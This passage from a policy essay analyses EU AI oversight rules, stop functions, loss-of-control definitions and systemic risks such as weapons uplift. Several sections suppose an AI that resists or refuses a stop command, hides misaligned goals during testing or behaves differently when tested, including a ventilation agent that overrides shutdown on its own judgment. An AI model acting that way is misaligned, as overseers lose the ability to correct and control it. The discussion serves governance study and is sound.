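The group's final Guidelines describe three ways to arrange oversight. With a human in the loop, someone can intervene in every decision cycle of the system, though the group thought this was neither possible nor desirable in many cases. With a human on the loop, people can intervene during the design cycle and monitor the system's operation. With a human in command, people can oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decide when and how to use it, or not to use it in a particular situation.

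In the hospital, a nurse who approves every urgency score is in the loop. An engineer at the vendor who helped design the program and now watches its error rates is on the loop. A medical director is in command if she can keep the program out of the children's ward. The group's definition of "on the loop" is weaker than the usual one. In debates about autonomous weapons, the term normally means someone can override the machine while it runs, but the group mentioned only intervention during design and monitoring afterwards.

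The AI HLEG's December 2018 draft called the requirement "Governance of AI Autonomy" and sorted systems into five levels of autonomy. At level four, a system with a set of goals can choose its own actions and plans, which describes today's AI agents fairly well. The group wanted stricter testing of more autonomous systems, and it wanted developers to ensure that systems "continue to behave as intended when feedback signals become sparser". The second measure concerns what a system does when people guide it less, so it is closer to loss of control than any of the three arrangements in the final text of April 2019, which left it out.

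The group repeatedly addressed how to stop a system. The draft required developers to consider a "stop button" for systems that learn by themselves or make decisions autonomously. The final Guidelines called for a fail-safe shutdown, with a way to resume operation after a forced stop. Their trial checklist also included a question about whether the stop procedure ends the whole process, ends part of it or hands control to a person. ALTAI, the revised checklist of 2020, kept the question about a stop button or a procedure to abort an operation safely, and added one about training for the people who oversee the system. The group did not ask in any of these versions whether a system might work against its own stop button.

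### Oversight in Article 14

Article 14 of the AI Act makes oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems. Providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use, according to INNOQ's *Article 14*, an online copy of the text. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly and stay alert to automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong.

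Under *Article 14* of the EU AI Act, an overseer must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, or decide not to use the system in a particular situation. She must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the deployer generally can't act on a match until at least two competent people have confirmed it.

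Engineers know how to build a good stop function for a single machine. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue of tests for AI products, adapts its criteria for a stop function from a safety standard for industrial robots. The stop function must take priority over the application's other functions and shut down all threats from the parts it controls. It must stay active until someone resets it and explicitly confirms the reset. The catalogue also warns that a sudden shutdown can itself be dangerous, so users need instructions.

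Article 14 leaves much of this open. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) points out that requiring a stop rarely helps without settling who may order one, what counts as a safe state, what to do if the system resists, and who is responsible if nobody acts in time. Of the 40 AI governance instruments he examined from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, only seven contained binding duties on stopping, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop or when a system may restart.

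Article 14 also applies only to high-risk AI systems. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that most AI agents are AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. An agent that writes software for a bank may match none of the uses in Annex III, so its provider would have no duty under Article 14 even after the high-risk rules start to apply. Article 14 doesn't apply to the underlying model either.

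### Two definitions of losing control

Under the Code, people lose control of a model when they can't reliably direct, modify or shut it down. The Code lists several possible sources of this risk: misalignment with what people intend or value, deception, power-seeking, resistance to changes in the model's goals, self-reasoning, self-replication, self-improvement, and creating or improving other AI without human direction. These are all things a model does or tends to do, so the list leaves out failures by the people overseeing it, such as an exhausted nurse who has stopped reading its scores.

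The 2025 International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control more narrowly than the Code does. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes the report's definition, which requires that one or more general-purpose systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. If a company spent an afternoon unable to shut down a model and then succeeded, people would have lost control under the Code's definition but probably not under the report's.

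The report also distinguished active loss of control, where a system undermines human control, from passive loss of control, where people stop exercising meaningful oversight for other reasons. An oversight requirement is a natural way to deal with the passive kind, but it is less clear whether the 2019 list was enough to deal with the active kind.

### Oversight as a control loop

Barrett and colleagues analysed loss of control with a method from safety engineering that combines STAMP, a theory of why accidents happen, with STPA, a procedure for finding hazards before they cause accidents. Under STAMP, safety depends on controls that keep a system within set limits, and accidents happen when those controls fail. This can happen even when every part works as designed, because the parts can still interact badly.

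In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), an employee who supervises an AI agent that maintains a company's software is the controller. The agent's logs are the sensor through which she observes it, and her understanding of the agent is the process model. Her commands, including the command to stop, reach the agent through an actuator. The agent and the software it works on are the controlled process. Analysts look for control actions that the controller fails to take, takes unnecessarily, takes at the wrong time, or keeps up for the wrong length of time. For example, she might send the stop command too late, two minutes after the agent has deleted the customer records.

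The control loop makes it easier to see the assumptions behind an oversight requirement: the overseer can see what matters, understand it in time and intervene, and the system does not act against the intervention. Barrett and colleagues identify ways each assumption can fail.

Their analysis covers only one human controller supervising a system already in operation. It leaves out interacting agents, systems that improve themselves and cases with no single controller. They didn't compare STPA with other methods, and they tried their framework on an invented case, an AI agent that monitors chats for an intelligence agency. They call it an open question whether the framework would work for AI far more capable than people. The analysis helps organise possible failures but doesn't estimate how likely they are.

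### Can the overseer see what matters?

A nurse who checks a triage score has one number to consider and a patient she can examine, while the supervisor of an agent has to follow its plans, its choice of tools, the data it sends to them and its messages to other programs. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) reviewed research on people who oversee automated systems and found that this information is dense, arrives quickly and is spread across components that can change or disappear. The supervisor may be unable to find out even why an agent changed its plan. The agent's explanation may not help, because the reasoning it displays doesn't always reflect what drove its actions.

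Human oversight also gets harder as the number of agents grows. If a company runs 50 agents and each takes an action every ten seconds, together they take 18,000 actions an hour. A supervisor who needs 20 seconds to check an action can check 180 an hour, or 1% of them. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages during a test, according to Perez. At ten seconds per message, one person would need almost five working weeks to read them.

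The company could show its supervisor only the actions that seem risky. This would make her job possible, but she would depend on the program that selects them and could not easily notice risky actions it left out.

### Can the overseer understand it in time?

People often accept a machine's mistake even when they can see the evidence themselves. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified 79.7% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions were wrong much more often than a hospital would accept from a real product, so the study is better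 evidence that people follow bad advice than of how often they do so in clinics.

Long use may also weaken the skills that an overseer needs. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. This was not a randomised trial, so other changes during that time may explain the drop. Still, the result fits what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983, that the more a machine does by itself, the less prepared its operator is for when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues apply this idea to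 AI agents.

Agents also ask for approval repeatedly, and Mitchell and colleagues describe the "approval fatigue" that follows, when users stop paying attention to what they approve. Requests that look harmless individually may also add up to a problem. Gardhouse and colleagues recount an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran an office vending machine. It found good suppliers and adjusted its stock to what employees wanted, but lost money over the month because it sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to anyone who asked. A manager who approved each discount separately could easily have missed the pattern.

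A person can sometimes catch a machine's mistake. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. In *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"*, Leins argues that merely being on the loop will almost certainly not let anyone pause, question and stop a machine as Petrov did. Petrov had a few minutes and one main question to answer, while a person supervising 50 agents has neither advantage.

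Some of these problems have partial remedies. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that developers build in pauses before important decisions, and that employers rotate overseers, train them to recognise fatigue and let them practise the work without AI. Regulators could ask for all of this under a requirement like the 2019 one. But if they only order people to be vigilant, the law may require something people cannot do. An article in the JOLT Digest, published by a Harvard law journal, describes a trap in which operating a system at all becomes a breach of duty because nobody could supervise it adequately. The human overseer then takes the blame for the system's defects.

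### Can the overseer intervene?

A stop button is useful only if someone presses it. Perez describes a February 2026 accident at a Massachusetts station in which a man fell on an escalator and his clothing caught in the steps. Other passengers walked past for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. The danger was visible, and anyone present had the right to stop the escalator. With an AI agent, an employee may be unsure whether anything is wrong and whether she has the authority to interrupt it.

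Perez also looked for stops in about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI. He had two language models from different companies classify them independently, using rules he fixed in advance. Of the 1,213 incidents he kept, about 80% involved no stop. Where someone could have stopped the system but didn't, the missing element for informational, economic and societal harms was mostly legal or institutional, such as the authority to act. For physical harms and agents, it was mostly technical. The 80% figure probably overstates how often stops fail, because an incident that someone stops early may never reach a database. The difference between types of harm is more informative, since it suggests that clearer authority would do less for agents than for other systems.

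People may also be unwilling to stop a system they depend on. Barrett and colleagues describe controllers who know they should take a system offline but hesitate because of lost revenue, disruption to essential services or their own past commitment to the project. If the hospital's nurses can no longer triage quickly without the program, switching it off might harm more patients than leaving a known fault in place, so the hospital has less freedom to use the button even though it still works.

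Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *The "big red button" is too late*, object that an emergency button focuses attention on the point when a system has already "gone rogue". By then, the damage may be done. This is a good reason to take other measures alongside the button rather than to leave it out.

### Will the system accept the intervention?

The evidence on human overseers is about systems that make mistakes. The radiologists were sometimes given wrong suggestions, but they were free to ignore them. Better training and clearer screens would help with mistakes, but they would help much less if a system disobeyed an instruction to stop because it conflicted with the system's own goals.

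Barrett and colleagues include in their control loop the possibility that an AI system has goals that differ from those its designers intended, and obeys commands only when they don't interfere with those goals. Tests before release might not reveal the difference, because the intended and actual goals could lead to the same behaviour in every situation tested. The overseer would then misunderstand the system, and might be unable to rely on a well-designed stop procedure even with excellent information and plenty of time.

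An AI can refuse a command without having bad goals. In another of their scenarios, the AI understands the purpose of the system better than its controller does and declines a command that would create a hazard. An agent that runs a hospital's ventilation might ignore an order to shut down because patients need the air. It could be right, but its operators would still have lost the ability to direct it reliably. The Article 14 solution, a halt in a safe state, works here only if someone has defined the safe state in advance and the agent accepts that definition.

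### The case for the 2019 requirement

The best argument for the 2019 requirements is that they don't rely on a person continuously monitoring a system. The Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI says that constant intervention is often impossible, and its human-in-command approach includes deciding not to use a system. A company that can't supervise 50 agents could decide to run five, restrict what they can do, or do the work without them. The approach also covers wider social effects, so the company could refuse to use a system that it considered safe for itself but dangerous for others.

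The group also wrote that the less oversight a human can exercise over a system, the more extensive testing and stricter governance it needs. This improves on the draft, which tied extra testing to a system's autonomy. The final wording applies whether an overseer loses oversight because the agents are too fast, because she has lost her skills or because the system resists her. A developer who took this requirement seriously would test an agent very thoroughly and abandon it if the tests couldn't replace the missing oversight.

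Later work on supervision supports this approach. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) distinguishes oversight from control and identifies situations where no existing method of supervision is sufficient. Regulators and auditors can then ask whether anyone could meaningfully supervise a system in a given setting, and the 2019 requirement allows them to conclude that no one could.

The 2019 human oversight requirement can express the aim that people should stay in control, and it includes a sensible response for when they can't. It is much less useful for assessing whether people are likely to lose control of a particular model.

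### One product or every use of a model

A company designs a stop button into one system, and an inspector can press it to see whether the system halts. Loss of control, as the Code defines it, depends partly on a model's tendencies, which may appear in every product built on that model. A hospital's triage program, a homework app and a bank's software agent could each have a stop button that passes inspection, while the model they share has a rare tendency to resist correction during long tasks.

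A single deployer would probably not notice the tendency. Suppose it appears in one task in a million. A bank that tests its agent on 1,000 tasks has about a 0.1% chance of seeing it. But if all the products built on the model together perform 10 million tasks a day, it would appear about ten times a day. The bank could follow the 2019 advice carefully and still reasonably conclude that its agent was safe.

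Deciding not to use a system is similarly limited. The hospital's director can remove the triage program from her hospital, but she can't stop the bank from using the same model or change how the model behaves there. The model's provider can run far more tests, compare reports from different customers and retrain the model. It may also be able to withdraw the model everywhere, unless people have already downloaded copies.

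The provider may still fail. A tendency that appears once in a million tasks is hard for anyone to find, and a model that behaves differently during tests could mislead its provider as well as the bank. The Code doesn't remove this difficulty, but it gives the search to the company with the best chance of success and requires that company to consider deception and resistance to correction as possible sources of risk.

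The 2019 approach deals with passive loss of control better than the Code does. Providers who follow the Code must consider the level of human oversight when they look for sources of risk, but they can't see how tired a customer's staff are or how well they could work without AI. For example, a provider might find no sign that its model resists shutdown and still not know that nurses at a hospital can no longer triage without AI.

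## Could the seven requirements have covered the other systemic risks?

A developer who took the 2019 list seriously would have had to think about weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and failing infrastructure, as well as loss of control. But the list gave no method for estimating how large these risks are or deciding when they are too large to accept.

### Four risks and the requirements that fit them

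The table below matches the requirements to four risks. The first three are on the Code's fixed list. The Code mentions the fourth, disruption of critical sectors such as power or banking, only as an example of other risks to look for. The matches are inferred from the wording of the Guidelines, because the expert group never matched the requirements to these risks.

| Risk | Requirements that apply | What they would demand | What they would miss |
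|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons uplift: a model helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Technical robustness and safety | Consider how malicious people could abuse the system, and take steps to prevent it | How much help is too much, compared with what people could do without the model |
| Cyber offence | Technical robustness and safety | Protect the system from attack, and consider its abuse | Most of the harm to outsiders, since the security advice mainly protects the AI system itself |
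| Harmful manipulation | Human agency and oversight; transparency; societal well-being | Let people make informed decisions, tell them they are dealing with AI, and assess effects on elections | Campaigners who ignore all three, and small effects that add up across many products |
| Disruption of critical sectors | Technical robustness and safety; societal well-being | Prepare a fallback plan, and consider the effects on society | What happens when many organisations need their fallback plans on the same day |

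The seven requirements cover manipulation best. In *Trustworthy AI and Democracy*, Mentxaka, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) matched each of seven risks to democracy with at least two of the requirements. For damage to public debate, for example, they suggest independent audits, fact-checking sites and access to a wide range of sources, which they class under accountability, transparency and fairness.

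They acknowledge that nobody has tested this mapping. Some of the matches are also loose. For example, they list energy-efficient AI among the remedies for the undermining of democratic principles, and certified compliance with the requirements as a remedy for lost trust. Headings this broad make it easy to find a match for any risk. The mapping is good evidence that these dangers fit under the list's headings, but not that following the list would reduce them.

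Mentxaka and colleagues also describe "malicious AI swarms", networks of AI agents that maintain false identities across several platforms and fake a public consensus. The Guidelines address people who use AI in their work, but someone running a swarm to distort an election will not follow the Guidelines or complete their checklist. The provider of the underlying model might be able to stop that person if it looks for this kind of use.

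### Are these four risks a fair choice?

Anyone who wanted the 2019 list to fail could choose risks that it handles badly. One way to check is to compare the four with a broader survey of the literature. Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed academic writing on large-scale risks from AI. (Uuk's survey of experts on safety measures was a separate project.)

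They searched three databases and found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers independently screened the titles and abstracts, which left 112 documents to check in full, and they kept 86. From these they drew up 13 categories of risk: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare. They also listed 50 sources of risk, from biased training data to competition between countries.

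Weapons uplift belongs under warfare, cyber offence under security, and manipulation under democracy and information. Disruption of critical sectors has no separate category, though heavy reliance on AI in finance and healthcare is one of the 50 sources. So the four risks tend to involve attacks and breakdowns. The 2019 list names at least six of the 13 categories fairly directly: control, democracy, discrimination, the environment, fundamental rights and harms to non-humans. It has much less on the concentration of power or the failure of regulation. Even so, the list would probably do better if tested against all 13 categories than against the four risks.

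The taxonomy is a useful check but not fully independent, because the researchers took some of their search terms from the AI Act's own definition and examples. They searched only for work in English, included many documents that had not been peer reviewed, and read the final 86 quickly for this first version. They also did not judge how plausible any of the risks were. Counting categories therefore doesn't show how much the gaps matter. Covering 12 of the 13 isn't very reassuring if the missing one could kill millions of people.

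### A good model and a biological weapon

Suppose a company releases a general-purpose model that is accurate, secure, private, fair and well documented, but that also gives real help to novices who want to make a dangerous virus. It has 100 million users, and 1,000 of them want to start an epidemic. The model raises each of these users' chance of succeeding in a given year from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. The expected number of successful attacks therefore rises from one a century to one a year.

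These figures are invented, but they show why ordinary quality checks could miss the problem. The would-be attackers are 0.001% of users, so the company could measure accuracy, complaints and error rates for every group of customers and see nothing unusual.

Several of the model's good properties make the danger worse. Its accuracy helps the novice correct his mistakes. It is accessible, so he doesn't need a degree to use it. It explains its answers clearly, so he can understand why an experiment failed. It also has a human in the loop, since the novice reads every answer and decides what to do next. The privacy protections make little difference, because instructions for growing a virus aren't personal data.

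The model does not clearly meet all seven requirements. A careful developer would have found this danger under the headings on safety and societal well-being, but neither heading explains how to decide whether the model gave too much help.

The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran into a similar difficulty. Its guide to generative AI, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), describes 12 risks and labels each with characteristics from NIST's own list of what makes AI trustworthy. The labels for weapons are "safe" and "explainable and interpretable". The second does little to address the case of the novice, where clear explanations are part of the problem, so "safe" has to cover almost all of that risk.

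To assess the danger, NIST had to ask different questions, such as whether a lack of information is one of the main barriers for attackers and how well AI could help them overcome it. It cited studies in which language models gave minimal help beyond what a search engine offered. Those studies are more than two years old and are weak evidence about current models, but their method is still relevant. They compared what people could do with and without a model, a comparison that an inspector who looked only at the model's own properties would not have.

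### The case for a new category

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) defends the AI Act's distinction between systems that are dangerous because of a specific use and models that can be dangerous because of their capabilities. For example, the model behind a hiring program might also be able to help with a weapon.

Kierans and colleagues compare advanced AI with nuclear power, where an accident could do more damage than the industry could pay for. The comparison shows a weakness in the accountability requirement, which relies partly on redress. A patient who waited too long because of a bad triage score can receive an apology and compensation, but nobody can adequately compensate the victims of a large epidemic, so the law has to concentrate on prevention. The comparison is less helpful for judging probability because, as they recognise, the sources and likelihood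 of catastrophe are less clear for AI than for a reactor.

The older requirements are also harder to apply to a model with no fixed use. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of AI that improves itself, treats trustworthiness as a question of whether people are justified in relying on a system for its intended use. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) points out that people use large language models far beyond the purpose they were trained for, and argues that traditional ideas of reliability then break down. An inspector can measure how often a triage program misses a heart attack, but can't produce one meaningful error rate for a model that also writes poems and repairs software. Neither paper uses this point to defend the EU's category, so that defence is a reconstruction.

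Some harms also build up across many systems without any one of them causing much harm. Uuk and colleagues concluded that systemic risks rarely have a single source and usually accumulate, more like climate change than a sudden accident. This is a good reason not to rely on checks of individual systems, but a weaker reason to adopt the category lawmakers chose, because the AI Act also starts from a single model.

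The remaining argument is that someone has to set a limit on risk. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) catalogue dangers and safeguards for general-purpose AI. They consider deciding whether a risk is acceptable to be arguably the hardest step in risk management, because it combines technical and moral judgment. In established fields, engineers can often look up the limit in a standard that lawmakers have approved, but no such standard exists for the most advanced AI. Gipiškis and colleagues think the moral judgment should reflect what society as a whole finds acceptable and should not be left to the company's engineers or managers.

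The 2019 list left each developer to decide alone when to abandon a design. A category with a stated limit would improve on this only if someone other than the developer helped set the limit, and under the Code providers still set their own.

### The case against

ALLAI has pressed for the 2019 list more persistently than most. Its founders were members of the expert group and helped write the Guidelines, according to ALLAI's *Horizon Europe*, so it is defending its own work. In late 2024 it objected that the first draft of the Code omitted the word "trustworthy", which had been in the title of the first consultation. In its *Draft GPAI Code of Practice Feedback* (2024), ALLAI asked the drafters to restore the word and base the Code on the Guidelines, including all seven requirements.

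It also recommended that companies answer "Question 0", which is whether anyone should develop and use the system at all. This is the right question for the model that helps the novice. A developer who asked it honestly might decide to leave some abilities out of the model or not to release it. But to answer the question, the developer would still need to know how much the model helps attackers and how much good it does for everyone else.

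ALLAI wanted the values behind the 2019 requirements included in the systemic risk category. In the same document, it asked the drafters to add seven more systemic risks, including environmental damage, the loss of human skills, and AI companies that become too big to fail. It did not say that the seven requirements made a separate category unnecessary. That stronger claim has to be inferred from what it wrote.

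That claim would go roughly as follows. The expert group said its list was open-ended and expected to revise it. By April 2019 the list already covered misuse and effects on democracy, and linked safety measures to a system's capabilities. The group could easily have added a paragraph on biological weapons. Developers were free to ignore the list because it had no legal force, and those who followed it had no good tests for the most serious dangers. Calling those dangers "systemic risks" does not make the requirements binding or provide the missing tests.

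Some of the later history supports this view. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes the Code as largely formalising what companies already did, and cites the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Those companies had started assessing weapons and cyber risks before the EU's duties applied to them. The measurement problem also remained after the change of category. ALLAI complained that the Code's first draft called for "best-in-class" tests without explaining what those were, though it saw progress in the final version.

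But making the misuse passage binding would not have been enough on its own. A company could have added a filter that blocks the word "anthrax" and claimed that it had taken steps to prevent abuse. To show that the filter was inadequate, a regulator would have needed an estimate of the remaining danger and a limit to compare it with. The seven requirements included neither, though lawmakers could have added both without using the term "systemic risk".

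ALLAI rejects such a limit. In its 2025 analysis it called all systemic risks "inherently unacceptable" and argued that commercial companies should not decide otherwise. The second point is much stronger than the first. In the Commission's view, a model with good safeguards still poses systemic risk, so if every systemic risk were unacceptable, hardly any of the most advanced models could be on the market. ALLAI doesn't seem to want that, because it describes the Code as a broadly positive step. More practically, it also asks that a company which accepts a systemic risk show what public benefit justifies it.

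### Would an eighth requirement have been enough?

Suppose the expert group had added an eighth requirement, with the invented wording "The system does not create unacceptable large-scale risk." This would cover the biological-weapon case directly. If it worked the same way as the other seven, critics of the new category would have a good argument that the EU needed only a longer list.

One difficulty is that the risk from a model can change while the model stays the same. The risk falls if governments stockpile an effective vaccine, and rises if companies that sell synthetic DNA stop checking their customers' orders. The model also adds less danger if a competitor releases an equally helpful one for anyone to download. The Code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), counts several such outside facts as sources of risk, including the balance between attackers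 and defenders and how vulnerable the affected environment is.

This doesn't disqualify the eighth requirement, because the group always meant its requirements to apply to a system in its setting.

The word "unacceptable" causes more trouble. All the requirements involve some judgment, such as how accurate a system must be. But an engineer can measure a triage program's error rate before the hospital debates what rate is acceptable. To apply the eighth requirement, the company would have to list the possible harms, estimate how likely and severe they are, and choose a limit. Those steps amount to a risk assessment, so the requirement would add only a record of the result.

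Researchers have come close to adding such a requirement. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* combines the expert group's list with several others into eight groups of requirements. One is "behavioral safety", which means preventing unacceptable harm from what a system produces or does. Another is human control, the practical means to inspect, redirect, interrupt or correct a system. So a list can include a heading for severe harm. But the 2019 Guidelines already told developers to prevent "unacceptable harm", so the eighth requirement is less new than it looks. The critics are right that the list didn't need another heading, but it did need a procedure for applying its existing wording.

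### Properties as evidence

Some researchers combine the two approaches by treating the properties as evidence in a risk assessment. *A Framework for Responsible AI Systems* (2025) describes requirements for trustworthy AI as central to several institutions' risk-management frameworks, including NIST's.

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) gives voluntary guidance on how this could work for developers of the largest models. The developer evaluates the model for characteristics such as safety and reliability. Separately, it looks for ways the model could cause severe or catastrophic harm, including weapons misuse, manipulation and failures that hit many important services at once. It also tracks important risks that it can't yet measure. The developer sets its own limits on the risk it will tolerate,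 and uses them along with its findings to decide whether to go ahead with each major stage of development or release.

In such an assessment, the same property can count for a model, count against it or barely matter. A checklist that awards a tick for each good property can't make these distinctions. The accuracy of the model that helps the novice is a concern because it makes the instructions more likely to work. Its security is reassuring because it makes the model harder to steal and strip of its safeguards. Good documentation lets an outside expert check the company's reasoning. The model's fairness to different groups of users has almost no bearing on the weapons risk.

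The 2019 requirements are still useful as a checklist. Gipiškis and colleagues recommend checklists as one way to keep a safety team from overlooking a source of risk, and they designed their own catalogue to serve as one, though they warn that no such list is complete. The seven requirements could prompt a team to look for discrimination or weak oversight, but the team couldn't use them to decide when to stop a release.

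The drawback is that if fairness is only one input to a company's estimate of large-scale risk, the company might release a discriminatory model because the discrimination doesn't push the estimate over the limit. A regulator could keep the expert group's absolute protection for rights such as human dignity by making respect for them a separate requirement, and use risk limits for dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks. The company would have to satisfy both before releasing the model.

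## What did the systemic-risk rules leave out of the 2019 list?

Much of what the expert group asked for in 2019 had nothing to do with catastrophes, and the systemic-risk rules do little to address it. For example, the group wanted developers to check whether a hiring program discriminates against women, explain decisions to the people they affect and give those people a way to complain. Other laws cover some of this, with large gaps, but hardly any binding rules cover stakeholder participation or the environment.

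### Where six of the concerns went

The table shows what EU law requires on six of the group's concerns outside the systemic-risk rules.

| 2019 concern | General-purpose models | High-risk systems | Other EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Document methods for detecting bias in the data | Look for bias in the data and correct it | Equality law, mainly for work, goods and services |
| Privacy | Nothing specific | Safeguards for sensitive data | Data protection law |
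| Explanation to affected people | None; documents go to regulators and business customers | Explain some decisions on request | Data protection law, for some fully automated decisions |
| Redress | None for the people affected | Complaints to a national authority | Compensation under data protection and equality law |
| Participation | None | None in the core requirements | Very little |
| Environment | Document the model's energy use | None in the core requirements | Energy reporting by large data centres |

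Of the omitted requirements, privacy lost the least protection, because data protection law applies to personal data whatever model a company uses. The environment lost much more. Under Annex XI of the AI Act, a provider must record a general-purpose model's known or estimated energy consumption, but there is no limit on that consumption. Providers of most openly released models don't have to keep even that record, unless the model is in the systemic-risk class.

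Redress is weak for people harmed by a model. The Act expressly gives companies that build products on a model the right to complain to the AI Office about its provider, but it doesn't give the same right to a job applicant rejected by one of those products.

The HLEG also wanted developers to consult affected people throughout a system's life. According to ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice*, the final Code includes a principle of cooperation with outsiders, including lay representatives of civil society, which the organisation had long wanted. But the principle is in the Code's recitals, so signatories don't commit to any particular consultation.

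### How discrimination left the main list

In the Code's first draft, of November 2024, large-scale discrimination was on the main list of systemic risks, alongside cyber offence and loss of control. By March 2025 the main list contained only the four risks that every signatory of the safety chapter must now assess. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) moved risks to fundamental rights to a separate list "for potential consideration". The examples included discrimination, loss of privacy, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. The separate list also included risks to the environment and democratic processes, and providers could choose whether to assess any of the risks on it.

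Oliver and colleagues, the independent experts who chaired the drafting, said they wanted the main list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They thought some of the risks they had left out were serious, but that other rules dealt with them better. They named the AI Act's chapters on systems, data protection law, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. They also wanted the Code to leave room for further risks, because they thought it unwise to fix a small set when so much was uncertain.

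This answer was good for privacy but weaker for discrimination. The chairs didn't mention equality law, and one of the main rules they relied on, the Act's duties on biased data in hiring programs, had not yet started. Those duties were then due in August 2026, but lawmakers have since postponed them to December 2027, which the chairs could hardly have foreseen.

The third draft also made it harder for the public to check what companies had left out. The second draft required companies to publish their safety frameworks and Model Reports, with sensitive parts removed. The third required publication only where it was necessary to assess and reduce systemic risks, which the chairs thought matched the Act better. A company would still explain in its Model Report how it had selected risks, but the public might not see the explanation.

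The final Code of July 2025 reversed part of the change by dropping the division between "selected" and "other" risks, so a company now has to look for risks to fundamental rights as well. ALLAI had objected to the division, arguing that the most advanced models can endanger almost every fundamental right.

ALLAI also criticised the drafting process. The organisers had promoted it as open to more than a thousand participants, but it ended with several closed workshops for providers, and ALLAI thinks the Code mostly reflects the industry's views. Companies do seem to have had better access near the end, but the drafts also gave rights risks more weight again in that period, so the industry's access can't have determined everything in the Code.

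### Does the final Code take rights seriously?

ALLAI welcomed the final text because it no longer treats rights as secondary, but Hacker and colleagues concluded that it sidelines them. They note that the four specified risks barely mention fundamental rights, except to a limited extent under harmful manipulation. They think the open search leaves it uncertain whether companies and the AI Office will consider discrimination in practice.

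The two judge different parts of the procedure. ALLAI is right that a company can no longer ignore rights when it looks for risks. But the company can still remove discrimination from its list, though not cyberattacks, if it decides that the risk doesn't meet the definition of systemic risk. OpenAI's public framework has no tiers for discrimination, as Hacker and colleagues would expect, though the full version may contain some.

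Hacker and colleagues describe considerable tension during the negotiations over whether to include harm to rights. Such harm may be more likely to happen now and to affect many vulnerable people, but including it would have made compliance costs harder for companies to predict. That is a poor reason to leave out duties on discrimination, since the cost of assessing loss of control is also hard to predict. Writing those duties clearly would be a better response.

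### Are these harms specific to advanced models?

The case for the shorter list rests largely on the requirement that a systemic risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. If an old model discriminates as much as a new one, rules for the most advanced models are an odd way to address that discrimination. Hacker and colleagues tested this argument on discrimination, false statements and environmental damage, and concluded that only false statements are hard to fit into the Act's definition.

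Hacker and colleagues cite mixed research on discrimination. Further training with feedback from people or other AI models can reduce some explicit biases in larger models. For example, a model may learn to reject the statement that women make worse engineers. But implicit bias, such as suggesting engineering jobs to men more often, seems to increase with model size in Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT models. They also argue that the most advanced models do more damage because people use them for more purposes and trust them more. They conclude that large-scale discrimination counts as a systemic risk.

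The finding on implicit bias supports that conclusion better than the argument about wide use does. An older, cheaper model can have just as many users, so wide use alone doesn't make a risk specific to advanced capabilities.

False statements fit the definition less well, because newer models generally make fewer of them. Hacker and colleagues mention a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT wrongly linked to the murder of children. They consider an isolated case like his a serious individual harm. The harm becomes systemic, in their view, when false statements are so common that people stop trusting shared sources of information, including evidence in court. They admit that the Act's rules for general-purpose models do not easily cover this, so their example partly supports the chairs.

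Other laws fill only part of that gap. The Norwegian man could rely on data protection law, which requires personal data to be accurate, but that law wouldn't help someone who received false information about a medicine. The Digital Services Act could apply if the chatbot were part of a very large platform or search engine. Otherwise, the false advice might not break any rule designed to prevent it.

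Hacker and colleagues think environmental damage meets the Act's definition of systemic risk, because advanced models use disproportionate amounts of energy and water. They single out "reasoning" models, which do much more computation before they answer. This is plausible, but the damage depends on the amount of computation, not directly on what a model can do. An old model that answers a billion questions a day could use more electricity than an advanced one with few customers. Limiting energy use directly, or putting a price on it, would cover both models.

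### Wide harm without a high-risk use

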